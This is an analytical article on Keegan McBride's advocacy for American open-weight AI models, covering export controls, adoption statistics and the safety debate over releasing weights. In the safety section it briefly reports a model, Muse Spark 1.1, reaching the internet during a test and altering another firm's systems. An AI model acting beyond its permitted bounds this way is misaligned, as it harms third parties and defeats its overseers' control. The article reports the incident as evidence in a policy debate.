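# Keegan McBride on open-source AI, sovereign AI and AI in government

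## Who Keegan McBride is and how his position developed

Keegan McBride is an American scholar of digital government who writes about artificial intelligence, state power and the rivalry between the United States and China. He is Director for Science and Technology Policy at the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change (TBI), a London organisation run by the former British prime minister that advises governments. McBride wants the United States to encourage the release of AI models that anyone can download, so that the rest of the world builds on American technology rather than Chinese. He tells other governments that sovereignty over AI means being able to choose, use and replace AI systems, which does not require owning all of them. His support for downloadable models is in tension with his 2023 call to "limit and control access" to the most advanced AI.

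### Career and affiliations

McBride comes from Washington State but trained in Estonia, whose government moved its public services online earlier and more fully than most. At Tallinn University of Technology he wrote a master's thesis, *Government as a Platform* (2017), and a doctoral thesis, *Open Government Data Co-Created Public Services* (2020). Both are about data that public bodies publish for anyone to reuse, and the public services that people outside government can help build with it. At the same time, according to his profile in ETIS, the Estonian research register, he was chief technical consultant to the country's open data portal and managed a university laboratory called GovAiLab. He also worked with the OECD on a report about AI in government. The University of Oxford lists *Hello, World*, about the use of AI in the public sector, among his publications for 2019, three years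 before ChatGPT came out.

After a postdoctoral post at the Hertie School in Berlin, McBride moved to the Oxford Internet Institute, a university department that studies the internet's effects on society. He lectured there on AI, government and policy, and directed a master's course. He also led a project, *Bureaucracy and Artificial Intelligence*, based on the premise that AI would probably strengthen the state rather than replace it. The project was meant to examine how an agency's established values and ways of working interact with those of a new AI system. McBride planned to review the literature and then compare four AI projects, one each in Denmark, Estonia, Germany and the United Kingdom.

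McBride has left his lectureship at Oxford, although his pages at CNAS (the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank on defence and national security) and at Lawfare, a site on law and security, still list it as current. In 2025 The AI Summit London introduced him as a senior policy adviser at TBI who had "previously worked" at Oxford. The Oxford Internet Institute, announcing a talk he gave on 1 June 2026, also placed the lectureship before his move to TBI. It listed him as a director at TBI, an adjunct senior fellow at CNAS, a senior fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) and a fellow at the Hertie School. The director's title is fairly new, since DLD News, the magazine of a Munich technology conference, still listed him as a senior policy adviser in January 2026.

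His three policy organisations differ in how much they disclose about money from AI companies. FAI, a technology think tank that began in Silicon Valley and is now based in Washington, names many but not all of its backers, and some of its individual donors are anonymous. Its *About* page lists Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Reflection AI and the venture capital firm a16z among its corporate supporters and event sponsors, without giving amounts or separating supporters from sponsors. These companies have different stakes in the argument over open models. Reflection AI's business is releasing them, while Anthropic keeps its models closed. FAI's philanthropic backers include Coefficient Giving and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which also fund a good deal of research on the dangers of AI. FAI generally takes no positions as an institution and lets its staff disagree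 in public.

CNAS takes no institutional positions and says it has sole editorial control over its work. It accepts money from corporations, governments, foundations and individuals, and publishes a list of its donors every year. It generally refuses anonymous gifts but sometimes makes exceptions for individual donors.

In the summary of its 2024 accounts, TBI reported turnover of $161.3 million and described its funding as diversified, but named no donors. The largest known donor is Larry Ellison, co-founder of Oracle, which sells databases and rents out computing capacity for AI. The New Statesman found that his personal foundation had given or pledged at least £257 million to TBI since 2021, and pointed out that Oracle has a commercial interest in who gets access to British public data. None of these disclosures links a gift to McBride's own work.

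### Weights, open models and the AI stack

An AI model like those behind chatbots consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a fairly short program that does arithmetic with them. During training, a computer predicts something, typically the next fragment of a text, measures the error, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After an enormous number of repetitions, the weights hold what the model has learned. They fit in a file, and anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model.

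The developer of a closed model keeps the model's weights on servers it controls. Users send requests and get answers, and the developer can watch for misuse, change the model, raise the price or cut a customer off. The developer of an open-weight model puts the weights online, so people can run the model on their own machines, train it further and keep it for good. The developer cannot see what they do with it or take it back.

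McBride usually calls such models "open source", a software term that fits them only loosely. Anyone who has a program's source code, the text that programmers write, can read how the program works, alter it and rebuild it from the beginning. The nearest equivalent for a model would be its training data plus the code that turned the data into weights. Many developers who publish weights withhold one or both, so someone who downloads the weights can use and adapt the model but cannot inspect everything that went into it or make it again. Kevin Frazier, the host of a Lawfare podcast about these models, remarked that "open source" is "capable of nearly endless definition". Policy writers now often prefer the narrower term "open-weight", as Meyers (2026) does in *Where the Weight Lies*, an article on what a ban on such models would look like and whether a government could carry one out.

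Models are one layer of the AI stack, the set of things that AI depends on. Energy, chips and data centres are at the bottom, data and models are above them, and the applications that people use are at the top. A country may lead in one layer and depend on other countries for the next. In 2023 McBride was mostly interested in the lower layers. He used the phrase "cables, concrete, and steel" for the undersea cables that carry data between continents and the data centres full of GPUs, chips that perform many calculations at once.

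### Two essays of June 2023

At the end of May 2023, hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety that put the risk of human extinction from AI on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. McBride responded to such fears two weeks later in a post for the Oxford Internet Institute, *AI, Geopolitics, Regulation, and Digital Innovation*. "No, AI will not bring about the end of the world," he wrote. He argued that AI makes systems more efficient, and so helps people and governments who do bad things do them better. His precedent was the internet, which authoritarian rulers found useful for controlling the population, although many had expected it to liberate people from dictators. He wrote that more authoritarian regimes have higher rates of internet penetration than less authoritarian ones.

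This argument concerns misuse and does not address the scenario that worried many of the signatories, in which developers lose control of a system more capable than they are. McBride offered no separate argument against that scenario. The harm from misuse also has no obvious limit, since if AI makes harmful people more effective, the size of the harm depends on how much more effective they become. Later the same month, McBride himself listed help with making bioweapons among the well-known risks.

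McBride also saw no sense in creating new agencies to regulate AI, especially a global one modelled on the IAEA, the United Nations body that inspects nuclear facilities. The law already punishes people who steal intellectual property, cause deaths or discriminate on protected grounds, whether or not they used AI. He concluded that governments should give existing regulators more skill and more power, each in its own field, which was the British government's plan at the time. This reasoning works well for a biased hiring tool, where there is a victim, an employer and a regulator who knows the field, but less well for the training of a general-purpose model, which may break no law and falls within no single regulator's field.

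The rest of the post is closer to his research. McBride argued that AI is both a "power amplifier" and a "bureaucracy reinforcer" because it lets a government process far more information than before. He expected the largest gains inside agencies, especially in defence, rather than in services that citizens see. Governments would first have to invest in digital identities, data management and platforms that let agencies' databases exchange information. Estonia had built most of this infrastructure years earlier. Private companies would supply and host the AI systems, so state and industry would grow together.

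McBride turned this into a strategy on 29 June 2023 with *Regulation is Not Enough*, an essay for Just Security, an online journal on law and national security. He observed that democracies were writing rules for AI while Russia and China were building and exporting an authoritarian alternative. He argued that rules binding only one side could not win such a contest, so democracies had to restrict access to the most advanced AI technologies and win what he called the race for AI supremacy. He named three sources of power that would decide that race.

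The first is innovation. Whoever builds and uses the best systems gains a geopolitical advantage, and competing private companies do most of the building. McBride thought authoritarian states had an edge here because they can collect and use sensitive personal and biometric data in ways a democracy never could. The claim is plausible for face recognition and police surveillance but much weaker for general-purpose language models. Their developers had relied largely on internet text, and McBride gave no evidence that surveillance data makes such models better. He himself said that American companies were ahead.

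The essay then describes who controlled the infrastructure for AI. American companies owned most of the world's deep-sea cables and data centres. Taiwan made most of the state-of-the-art chips, but with specialised equipment from the United States. (The most advanced chips also need lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes.) China was responding by improving its own chip industry and through its "digital Silk Road", under which Chinese telecommunications companies build data centres where Western providers are scarce. In 2022 the Biden administration restricted China's access to cutting-edge American hardware, and McBride reported that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, then bought $1 billion worth of hardware for its AI plans. He took the purchase as a sign of how much now depended on companies, since few states could spend as much.

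The remaining source of power he identifies is the integration of private firms into national strategy, for which he borrowed a theory from the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman. They argued in 2019 that global networks of finance, trade and data tend to grow around a few hubs, and that a government with legal authority over a hub can use it to watch what passes through or to shut others out. They call this "weaponized interdependence". One of their main cases is SWIFT, the messaging system that banks use for international payments. The United States searched its records for terrorist financing after 2001, and in 2012 American and European pressure got Iranian banks disconnected from it.

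McBride applied the idea to AI, where the hubs are data centres, cloud services and chip supply chains. Companies own these hubs, so they can decide which states and firms get to develop, train or deploy AI. He concluded that governments should support these companies and make them part of a wider geopolitical strategy. The theory does not fully support this advice. Farrell and Newman explain how a state gains power from a hub that it can command, whereas McBride described companies that set "the rules of the game" themselves, and mentioned experts who predicted that the technology industry would bring about the end of the state. He did not explain how a government that depends on such companies would get them to act on its behalf. His worry about their power also fits poorly with his view, two weeks earlier, that AI would make the state stronger.

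### From limiting access to defending open models

A chokepoint only works on a continuing supply. A government can stop chip shipments or order a company to close foreigners' accounts for its closed model, but it can't cut off access to weights that are already on a foreign hard drive. If "limit and control access" covered models as well as hardware, releasing weights would give up the kind of control that McBride was asking for.

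Within a year he was defending their release. On 6 June 2024 Just Security published his essay *Open Source AI*, in which he called open models an overlooked national security imperative. Late in 2024, again in Just Security, he warned that limiting American open models' ability to compete abroad would be "disastrous" for the country's security.

It is unclear whether McBride regards this as a change of mind. The only actual restriction he discussed in 2023 was the one on chips, and he did not mention open models. Keeping advanced chips from China is consistent with giving models to everybody. But he referred to "the world's most advanced AI technologies", which most readers would take to include models. On that reading, he dropped part of his earlier position.

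Changed circumstances may partly explain the shift in his position. In 2023 he described a clear American lead. By the end of 2024 he was writing that China had numerous models of its own that matched American ones and in some cases surpassed them, and there is little point in withholding a model from a rival that has an equivalent. He made the comparison while discussing Chinese use of Llama 1, which the American company Meta had released in early 2023 and which he by then called "ancient".

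His view of the contest itself changed less. In *Regulation is Not Enough* he expected that countries unable to build an AI industry would become "battlegrounds", where foreign companies fight for market share. In late 2024 one of his objections to limits on open models was that they would give much of the world market to America's adversaries. He had also noticed in 2023 that some of the countries caught in between were trying to escape that position. The European Union was pursuing "digital sovereignty" through projects such as GAIA-X, a plan for a European data infrastructure free from the influence of large companies. McBride doubted that GAIA-X would work, given its setbacks and the risk that private interests would take it over. He returned to the problem at TBI in *Sovereignty in the Age of AI*, which he wrote with four co-authors.

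## Why McBride wants the United States to lead in open models

McBride argued for open models in his two 2024 essays for Just Security, the later being *The United States Must Win The Global Open Source AI Race*. He extended the argument in 2025 in *America Can Still Lose the AI Race*, written with Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington.

McBride argues across the essays that most countries can't afford to train a frontier model, so they will build on models that somebody else gives away. Whoever supplies those models will influence technical standards, digital infrastructure and the values built into both. China intends to be the supplier, and will be if American developers don't release open models. Export controls on chips won't prevent this, because China keeps finding ways around them. They also antagonise countries that America needs as customers.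 McBride therefore wants the US government to help American companies release open models and get them used abroad.

McBride wrote the late 2024 essay in response to alarm over a Reuters report that Chinese researchers, some of them linked to the People's Liberation Army, had used one of Meta's Llama models for military purposes. At the time, a senior congressman was backing a bill that could have stopped American developers from publishing weights. McBride argued that policymakers should ask whether the world ought to rely on American AI or on Chinese open models. That question leaves out some options, since a government can also rent a closed model or use several suppliers at once.

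### Who builds on open models

McBride wrote that open models are "the only opportunity to engage with the technology" for many countries, because training costs so much. He is right that training is expensive. The ATOM Project's *Towards fully open models for US research & industry*, a 2025 manifesto for American open models, estimated that leading in open models alone would take several clusters of more than 10,000 advanced GPUs each. But "only" is too strong, because anyone with an internet connection can pay to use a closed model and, as McBride mentions, France and the United Arab Emirates have their own developers.

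A country that gets free weights also has to pay to run them. Lu and Winter-Levy (2025) pointed out in *The Other AI Race*, a Carnegie Endowment article on selling American AI to developing countries, that Africa and Latin America have almost no AI computing hubs. Small models ease this problem. *Open-weight models*, by the research group Epoch AI, lists the group's August 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a consumer's graphics card match frontier models within a year.

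*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) gives the fullest count of whose models people use. It covers about 1,500 language models on Hugging Face, the main website where developers publish weights. By March 2026, Chinese models had been downloaded 1.15 billion times, American models 723 million and European models 163 million. China had taken the lead only in summer 2025. Most of its downloads were of Qwen, a family of models from the e-commerce company Alibaba.

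A download here means any request for a model's files. A test program that fetches the same small model every night adds to the count each time, while a company that copies a large model once and serves millions of customers with it may add just one. Models with fewer than 10 billion weights make up about three quarters of all downloads. The count groups models by where their makers are headquartered, not by where the downloaders are, so it doesn't show whether the countries McBride has in mind, those unable to train their own models, are the ones building on Chinese weights.

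Derivative models are a better sign that people are building on a model. These are versions that somebody has trained further and re-uploaded with a tag naming the parent model. Lambert and Brand found that Chinese models were the parents of 70% of new derivatives in February 2026, up from 10% in November 2023. This count misses versions that a firm or ministry keeps private. Traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many different models, measures actual use. Among the ten open models with the most traffic each month, the Chinese share of the text processed rose from 2.8% to 72.7% in the 14 months to January 2026. All of these measures are incomplete, but they all moved toward Chinese models.

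China already supplies most of the open models that people are adopting, even though American developers release plenty. The ATOM Project counted about twenty laboratories in each country, but many of the American ones published smaller models on more restrictive terms. Strong American models do find users. Six months after its release, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had about 20 times as many downloads as the tenth-ranked model of similar size had at the same age. This supports McBride's view that American companies can win users back, and it suggests that those users care more about a model's quality and terms than about its country of origin.

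The Chinese lead over American open models in quality is now smaller. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, finds the day on which a publicly available closed model first reached an open model's score on an index of many tests. On 3 December 2026 the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, which scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, which Amazon had released two days before as Ergo, scored 323. This put it 177 days behind the closed frontier and about three months behind Kimi.

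Ergo is an improvement for American open models, which Lambert and Brand (2026), in *Podcast #21*, said had usually been eight to nine months behind the closed frontier, against four to six for Chinese ones. Kimi came close to the top when Moonshot first sold access to it in October. According to Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave it 55 points, more than OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and three fewer than the leader, Claude Opus 5.5.

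The size of the gap depends on the test. Epoch AI measured an average lag of four months on its general index between January and May 2026. In October it put the lag in cyber capabilities at six to seven months. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers can't see in advance. Public scores probably make open models look a little better than they are.

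Even a ten-month lag may not matter much for McBride's argument. In the Brookings Institution podcast *Why Washington fears China's open-source AI*, Chan (2026) estimated that Chinese models offer roughly 90% of the capabilities of American ones at a fraction of the cost. That is enough for a ministry to translate forms or answer routine questions. Lu and Winter-Levy expected such "good enough" models to spread in poorer countries even while America stayed ahead at the frontier, partly because Chinese developers seek customers there. Alibaba advertised support for 119 languages and dialects in its Qwen3 models, while Meta's Llama 4 covered twelve.

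### What the supplier gains

McBride's argument depends on open models giving influence to the country that leads in them, but he is least specific about how this would happen. In June 2024 he wrote in Just Security that whoever "builds, maintains, or controls" the open ecosystem would have a powerful influence on the digital future, and that Chinese dominance could embed "techno-authoritarian" values in critical infrastructure. He did not explain how a Chinese company would exert that influence through a model stored on someone else's server.

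The obvious objection is that an open model gives its country of origin little influence over users, because a foreign ministry that has downloaded Kimi no longer needs Moonshot, its developer. Chan names users' control over the model as one of the attractions of open models. Users can also change a model's politics. In February 2025 Perplexity, an American search company, retrained the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 to answer questions that Beijing censors, and published the result. This freedom also limits what America can gain, because an authoritarian government can train American values out of an American model in the same way. The military researchers who adapted Meta's Llama did not need to share the company's outlook.

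One reply is that people correct only the biases they notice. Lu and Winter-Levy worry less about crude propaganda than about small design choices that make China look good, and they think downloaded models carry this risk as well as those hosted by a Chinese company. An education ministry that adopts a model for its schools may never check how the model handles Taiwan. The worry is reasonable, but they offer no measurement of how much such models shift people's opinions.

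The other reply is that users get locked in, because changing a system costs money once engineers have learned it and built software around it. Lu and Winter-Levy make this case for cloud services and data centres, where leaving a supplier can mean new buildings, new software and retrained staff. Models alone seem much easier to drop. Lambert and Brand report that 57% of new derivatives in December 2023 were based on models by the French company Mistral. By February 2026 the share for all of Europe was 4%. Meta's share of open-model traffic on OpenRouter fell even faster, from 37.4% in January 2025 to zero by August.

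Some developers do stick with the models they know. Llama and Google's Gemma each kept about a tenth of new derivatives through a year with few new releases. The ATOM Project noted that much of the recent research on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for correct answers, had used Qwen models. The resulting methods and code are likely to suit Qwen best, and students who learn on it may well keep using it at work.

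Chips could lock users in more firmly. Nvidia has been expanding its open models, Nemotron, in the hope of raising demand for its chips and software, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). But Nvidia also profits when someone runs the Chinese model Qwen on its hardware, so the chip's nationality matters more here than the model's. The model's nationality would matter more if Chinese developers tuned their models for Chinese chips and exported the two together. DeepSeek's models can already run on Huawei's chips, though in 2025 China could not make enough of these chips even for its own needs.

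A developer can also keep some control over a model through its licence. Amazon's terms for Ergo include a share of revenue and rules on acceptable use. Brand called the spread of revenue-based licences a step backwards, because developers had already seen the benefits of permissive ones. Amazon may earn money from these terms, but each condition gives foreign users another reason to choose a model with fewer restrictions.

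All this suggests that weights alone give a supplier limited influence, which it has to earn again with each release. McBride's argument is much stronger when the model comes with cloud services, chips and trained people, and by 2025 he was asking for something closer to that.

### Chip controls and allies

In June 2024 McBride argued that Western restrictions had backfired. Chinese companies, cut off from American technology, had put their effort into open operating systems, chip designs and models, through which they could influence infrastructure worldwide. He cited the CHIPS Act as an example of the restrictions, but that law mainly subsidises American factories, and the controls came from Commerce Department rules of October 2022. The controls may well have encouraged the turn to open source, but Chinese companies also had commercial reasons for it. Chan observes that giving models away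 allowed developers with weaker products to catch up in adoption.

McBride and Thierer went further in their 2025 essay for the R Street Institute, writing that China's AI industry was "exploding, not slowing" despite the controls. They said it still got the computing power it needed because of smuggling and weak enforcement, and would probably make its own advanced chips before long.

Events since then support only part of this. Kimi is three months behind the frontier after four years of controls, which fits the claim that chip controls alone won't keep China far behind. But Chinese developers had been relying on a gap in the rules that let them rent Nvidia chips in data centres outside China. On 19 November 2026 the Commerce Department restricted this with a rule that its export control bureau, BIS (2026), presented as a way to stop companies getting around the existing restrictions. According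 to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), data centres now need a licence to use advanced chips to provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China.

A week later, unnamed sources told reporters that Moonshot expected the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all its overseas computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The article also describes delays at Moonshot's rival Z.AI, whose next flagship model could slip into 2027.

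Doubling the interval between releases would greatly increase the lag. By Raschka's method, a model falls one more day behind every day until a better one replaces it. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published the weights. If its successors also start 64 days behind, the lag would grow to about eight months before each new release on a six-month cycle, and to about fourteen on a yearly one. Other Chinese companies could release better models in the meantime, but many of them face the same rule. The doubled interval is still a forecast about a complete loss of access, made by people who may have an interest in how Washington interprets it.

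One of the sources in The Business Times blamed Z.AI's delay partly on increasingly effective safeguards against distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. This bears on McBride's argument in late 2024 that keeping models closed did little good because Chinese firms could easily copy their abilities through distillation. Chan doubts that distillation alone explains how close Chinese models have come, and also credits Chinese talent and investment. The source and Chan can both be right, and controls on chips and on copying could slow China's developers without stopping them. That would give American companies more time to win users and make it less certain that China will fill every gap they leave.

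McBride's complaint about allies began with the Diffusion Rule of January 2025, in which the Biden administration sorted countries into three tiers of access to advanced chips. Many allies, including Poland and Portugal, were placed in the second tier and faced limits on their access. McBride and Thierer called the effort to push out American technology firms a "direct consequence" of poorly communicated controls, which trade disputes then made worse. They gave no evidence for such a strong causal claim, and some of the effort predates the chip controls. France and Germany launched GAIA-X in 2020, two years before those controls. Concerns about price and privacy and a desire for independence would have caused some of this resistance anyway.

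The Trump administration dropped the Diffusion Rule in May 2025, but the November 2026 rule revives the problem on a smaller scale. It adds licence requirements for advanced chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, with an exclusion for qualifying American-owned customers. Thailand is a treaty ally, and Brazil and Indonesia are on the short list of countries that Lu and Winter-Levy urged Washington to court. The exclusion may help American cloud companies expand in these countries, but it also puts local firms at a disadvantage to American ones in their own country, the kind of treatment McBride warned about.

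### His requests and the 2025 AI Action Plan

In June 2024 McBride asked Western governments to adopt procurement rules that let public bodies use more open-source AI, provide new funding for its development, and make international agreements to cooperate on it. In the 2025 essay, he and Thierer included open models in a wider programme of export promotion. They wanted Washington to explain its chip controls more clearly to other countries, invest in digital public infrastructure in markets that China was courting, and spread AI through the American economy and government.

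The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 shares much with McBride's position. It credits open models with "geostrategic value" and calls for leading ones "founded on American values". It also proposes exporting packages of American chips, models and applications to allies, and faster adoption of AI inside government. Its funding proposals are more modest than his. They would give start-ups and academics better access to computing, but they include no programme to train a leading open model. The plan lets developers choose between open and closed release and gives open models no preference in procurement. Its chip policy goes against the spirit of McBride's advice, since it recommends tighter enforcement of American export controls and pressure, including tariffs, on allies who undercut them.

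The overlap doesn't show that McBride influenced the plan. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a federal agency, had supported openness in 2024, and DeepSeek's success in January 2025 had alarmed Washington. McBride and Thierer quoted Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, who was already promising to make exports easier. A month after the plan, McBride and Lambert discussed open models on Lawfare's podcast *Scaling Laws* (Rozenshtein, Frazier and colleagues, 2025). The hosts described a swift pivot to open source after early fears that the security risks outweighed the benefits.

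Government support may not be enough to give McBride the American models he wants. The ATOM Project welcomed the plan but said the country was still a long way from backing it with actual models. In November 2026 Lambert called the resignation of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, a major setback, because Huang had personally championed open models and paid for many of them. Lambert also quoted Dylan Patel, who runs the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, on why nobody had simply spent a few billion dollars to beat Kimi. Patel said most of the best researchers already work for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta.

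## Safety objections to releasing model weights

McBride's argument for American open models holds only if they do less harm than leaving open models to China would. In his late 2024 essay for Just Security, he granted two of the main risks. People who download a model can remove its safety features, and the developer can't monitor it for dangerous uses, which the provider of a closed model can do, "at least, in theory". He acknowledged a trade-off but thought critics overlooked how much open models would help American security in the long run.

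### The Llama episode and the ENFORCE Act

In the essay, McBride opposed the ENFORCE Act. After Reuters reported on Llama and the People's Liberation Army on 1 November 2024, Michael McCaul, then chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said Congress needed to pass the Act to "keep American AI out of China's hands".

McBride replied that Llama 1 was out of date and that China had equivalents. He expected distillation to undo the benefit of keeping models closed, and pointed out that Alibaba's Qwen still identified itself to users as Claude, Anthropic's closed model. He also warned about losing the market to China, and argued that a government that followed the critics' reasoning would soon have to block American AI from reaching the rest of the world or, eventually, anyone.

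McBride's points about Llama's age and China's own models are a good answer to McCaul, because an army with several equivalent models gains little from an old one. But they concern one model and one user, and are little help in judging the risk from a much stronger model or from a criminal group with no laboratory of its own.

The point about copying has held up well. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) reports that Anthropic later documented campaigns by three Chinese developers that put more than 16 million exchanges through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts. But copying on this scale takes money and skill, and Anthropic detected and counted the accounts, whereas nobody can count what people do with weights on their own machines.

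Regulation has not so far moved towards blocking all releases of model weights. The Biden administration's Diffusion Rule put export controls only on the weights of closed models, as Just Security's *Export Controls on Open-Source Models Will Not Win the AI Race* points out.

Some of McBride's evidence was more tentative than he made it sound. He cited a federal report as embracing openness. The report did advise against restricting weights, but it also found it "too difficult to conclude" whether open models posed more marginal risks than benefits. *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, quotes that passage. CSIS itself had found only preliminary evidence that open models "could" benefit the Defense Department, but McBride wrote "would" when he repeated its list of benefits.

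### The case against release

The safety case against releasing model weights starts from the fact that nobody can undo a release. In June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to two of its models. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality, so it disabled both models worldwide (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). If the weights had been public, the order would not have affected copies that people had already downloaded. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, argue that existing rules are not equipped for the risks of irreversible release.

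A model can also cause harm when its users have good intentions. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, describes how a testing company's configuration error let Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 get onto the internet during a cybersecurity test and alter another firm's internal systems. Meta could not withdraw a model that behaved like this once its weights were public.

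Releasing a model's weights is irreversible. This hardly matters when the model is weak, but it becomes a stronger objection as models improve. In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), Elizabeth Seger and colleagues argued that for some models then expected soon, the risks of release might outweigh the benefits, and that developers should look for other ways to provide those benefits.

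Many people worry most about biology. In a statement Anthropic published in July 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he feared that a sufficiently capable model could help someone make a pandemic virus quickly, while a defence would take years even in the best case. The evidence for this was thin in 2024, when CSIS noted that teams with a language model had done about as well in recent exercises as teams without one. Those results are now more than two years old, and they don't rule out that a later model could help more.

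Other critics object to the idea of an AI race. McBride shares that argument with many politicians and companies, and these critics do not single him out. The law professors Arbel and Tokson argue that AI has no finish line, and that a leader who speeds up tends to speed up its rivals too, because discoveries leak. As one example, they cite DeepSeek, which built smaller versions of its R1 model on Meta's openly released Llama. They also think that racing rewards developers for cutting tests short, and that each country's investment looks like a threat to the other, which then invests more.

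In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) accepts that countries are competing over AI and asks whether dropping safety rules would help one of them win. He reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two percent in thirteen months. Cutting safeguards would therefore give a country only a brief lead and leave every country exposed to cyberattacks, engineered diseases and systems that nobody can control.

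These criticisms only partly apply to McBride. His 2024 essays do not call for less testing, and a government could promote American open models while requiring developers to test each one first. But if the only question is whether the world will use American or Chinese models, any delay, including one for testing, appears to help China. The critics' case is also weaker if a lead disappears within months, because much of the protection gained by keeping a model closed disappears with it. The two sides would then disagree about how much those months of protection matter.

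### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds beyond what people can already do with existing tools, so it depends heavily on what is already available. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 groups could carry out a serious attack with the help of the best downloadable Chinese model. An American company then publishes a weaker model. Nearly everyone who might misuse it already has something better, so the number of groups stays close to 1,000. The marginal risk is close to zero, even if the American model looks alarming when tested on its own.

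Now suppose the company publishes a model much stronger than any available Chinese one, and the number of capable groups rises to 5,000. The marginal risk comes from the additional 4,000. If a Chinese developer would have published an equally strong model six months later, the American release has brought the danger forward by six months. That is less bad than creating a permanent danger, but defenders have six fewer months to repair their systems. The American weights may also help Chinese developers build their next model sooner.

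How much difference an open model makes also depends on who uses it. The Just Security essay on export controls notes that a state such as China may already have powerful closed models, while small groups rely more on open ones. The army researchers in the Llama episode were therefore among the users to whom an old American model made the least difference.

McBride's points about old models and China's equivalents apply only to the weaker release in this example, because the stronger one has no equivalent yet. His point about copying partly applies to the stronger one. Chinese companies could distil a closed American model and publish the result, so keeping the original closed would only delay the release of similar capabilities. Amodei, who wants a crackdown on distillation, agrees that it can bring Chinese developers to within a few months of the American frontier.

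His warning about losing the market applies to both releases, but it describes a benefit of publishing and gives no reason to think the risk is small. It is also weaker for the most capable models, because small models account for most downloads and American companies can compete for those users without publishing their best models.

American open models currently resemble the weaker release. Even the best of them, Amazon's Ergo, is behind Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, so McBride's defence fits what American companies are publishing now. It would fit less well if the United States followed his advice and its open models pulled far ahead. Using a rival's best model as the baseline could also let American and Chinese developers each justify a release by pointing to the other's last one, so that the total danger kept growing even though each step looked small.

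### Evidence from cyberattacks

The clearest recent evidence of misuse comes from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). On 24 November 2026 it reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). Attackers' costs had fallen, largely because hacking software was widely available "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", who sell unauthorised access to closed models. The attackers exploited familiar weaknesses, and the NCSC thought good security practice could prevent nearly all the attacks it had seen.

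Open models are already helping attackers, mostly by making known kinds of attack faster and cheaper. That can still add a lot of harm, because many organisations have weaknesses that nobody has bothered to look for. But the NCSC did not estimate how much of the rise was due to open models, and it mentioned stolen access to closed models alongside them. If American companies stopped publishing weights, attackers would still have Chinese models.

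Supporters of open models often reply that defenders benefit too. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports that David Chismon, a chief technology officer at the NCSC, thought in September that AI would help attackers more for the time being, because defenders could not yet use it as freely. Software makers had been issuing patches at record rates over the summer, but a comparable rise in attacks did not come until the autumn. However, Chismon was talking about AI in general, and a small organisation that can't afford a closed model may still be safer with an open one than with none.

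In December, the NCSC warned of a further jump in the abilities of frontier models in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). Epoch AI estimated in October that open models were six to seven months behind in offensive cyber capability. If that lag holds, they will reach the same level around the middle of 2027 whatever American companies do. Publishing the weights of such a frontier model today would probably make it stronger than the open models already available, and defenders would lose the months they would otherwise have to prepare.

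### Between a ban and unrestricted release

The Just Security essay rejects export controls on open models because foreign users could get around them and American developers would have to check who was downloading. It proposes that developers assess each model's risk against what is already available. Low-risk models would stay open to everyone, but only vetted researchers would get access to a model that could, for example, help design a biological weapon. Özcan and her co-authors also want the form of release to depend on assessed risk. Such a threshold would address McBride's fear of a policy that ends up blocking everything, since most models would fall below it.

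One objection is that testing an open model is pointless, because a malicious user will remove the safeguards it had when it passed. MacCarthy replies that people can remove the safeguards of closed models too. This is only partly convincing, since the provider of a closed model can notice the problem and close the account. A better answer is to test what the model can do with its safeguards switched off, because a malicious user will have that version.

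Developers can also stage a release by offering a model through their own servers first and publishing the weights after seeing how people use it. Moonshot already does something similar. It announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July, according to *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026). Kimi K3.1 Pro followed a similar timetable in the autumn, with the weights promised for 4 November. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) noted that nobody outside the company could check its figures until the weights came out. A gap of about eleven days leaves little time for outside testing, but a much longer one would send some users to a competitor.

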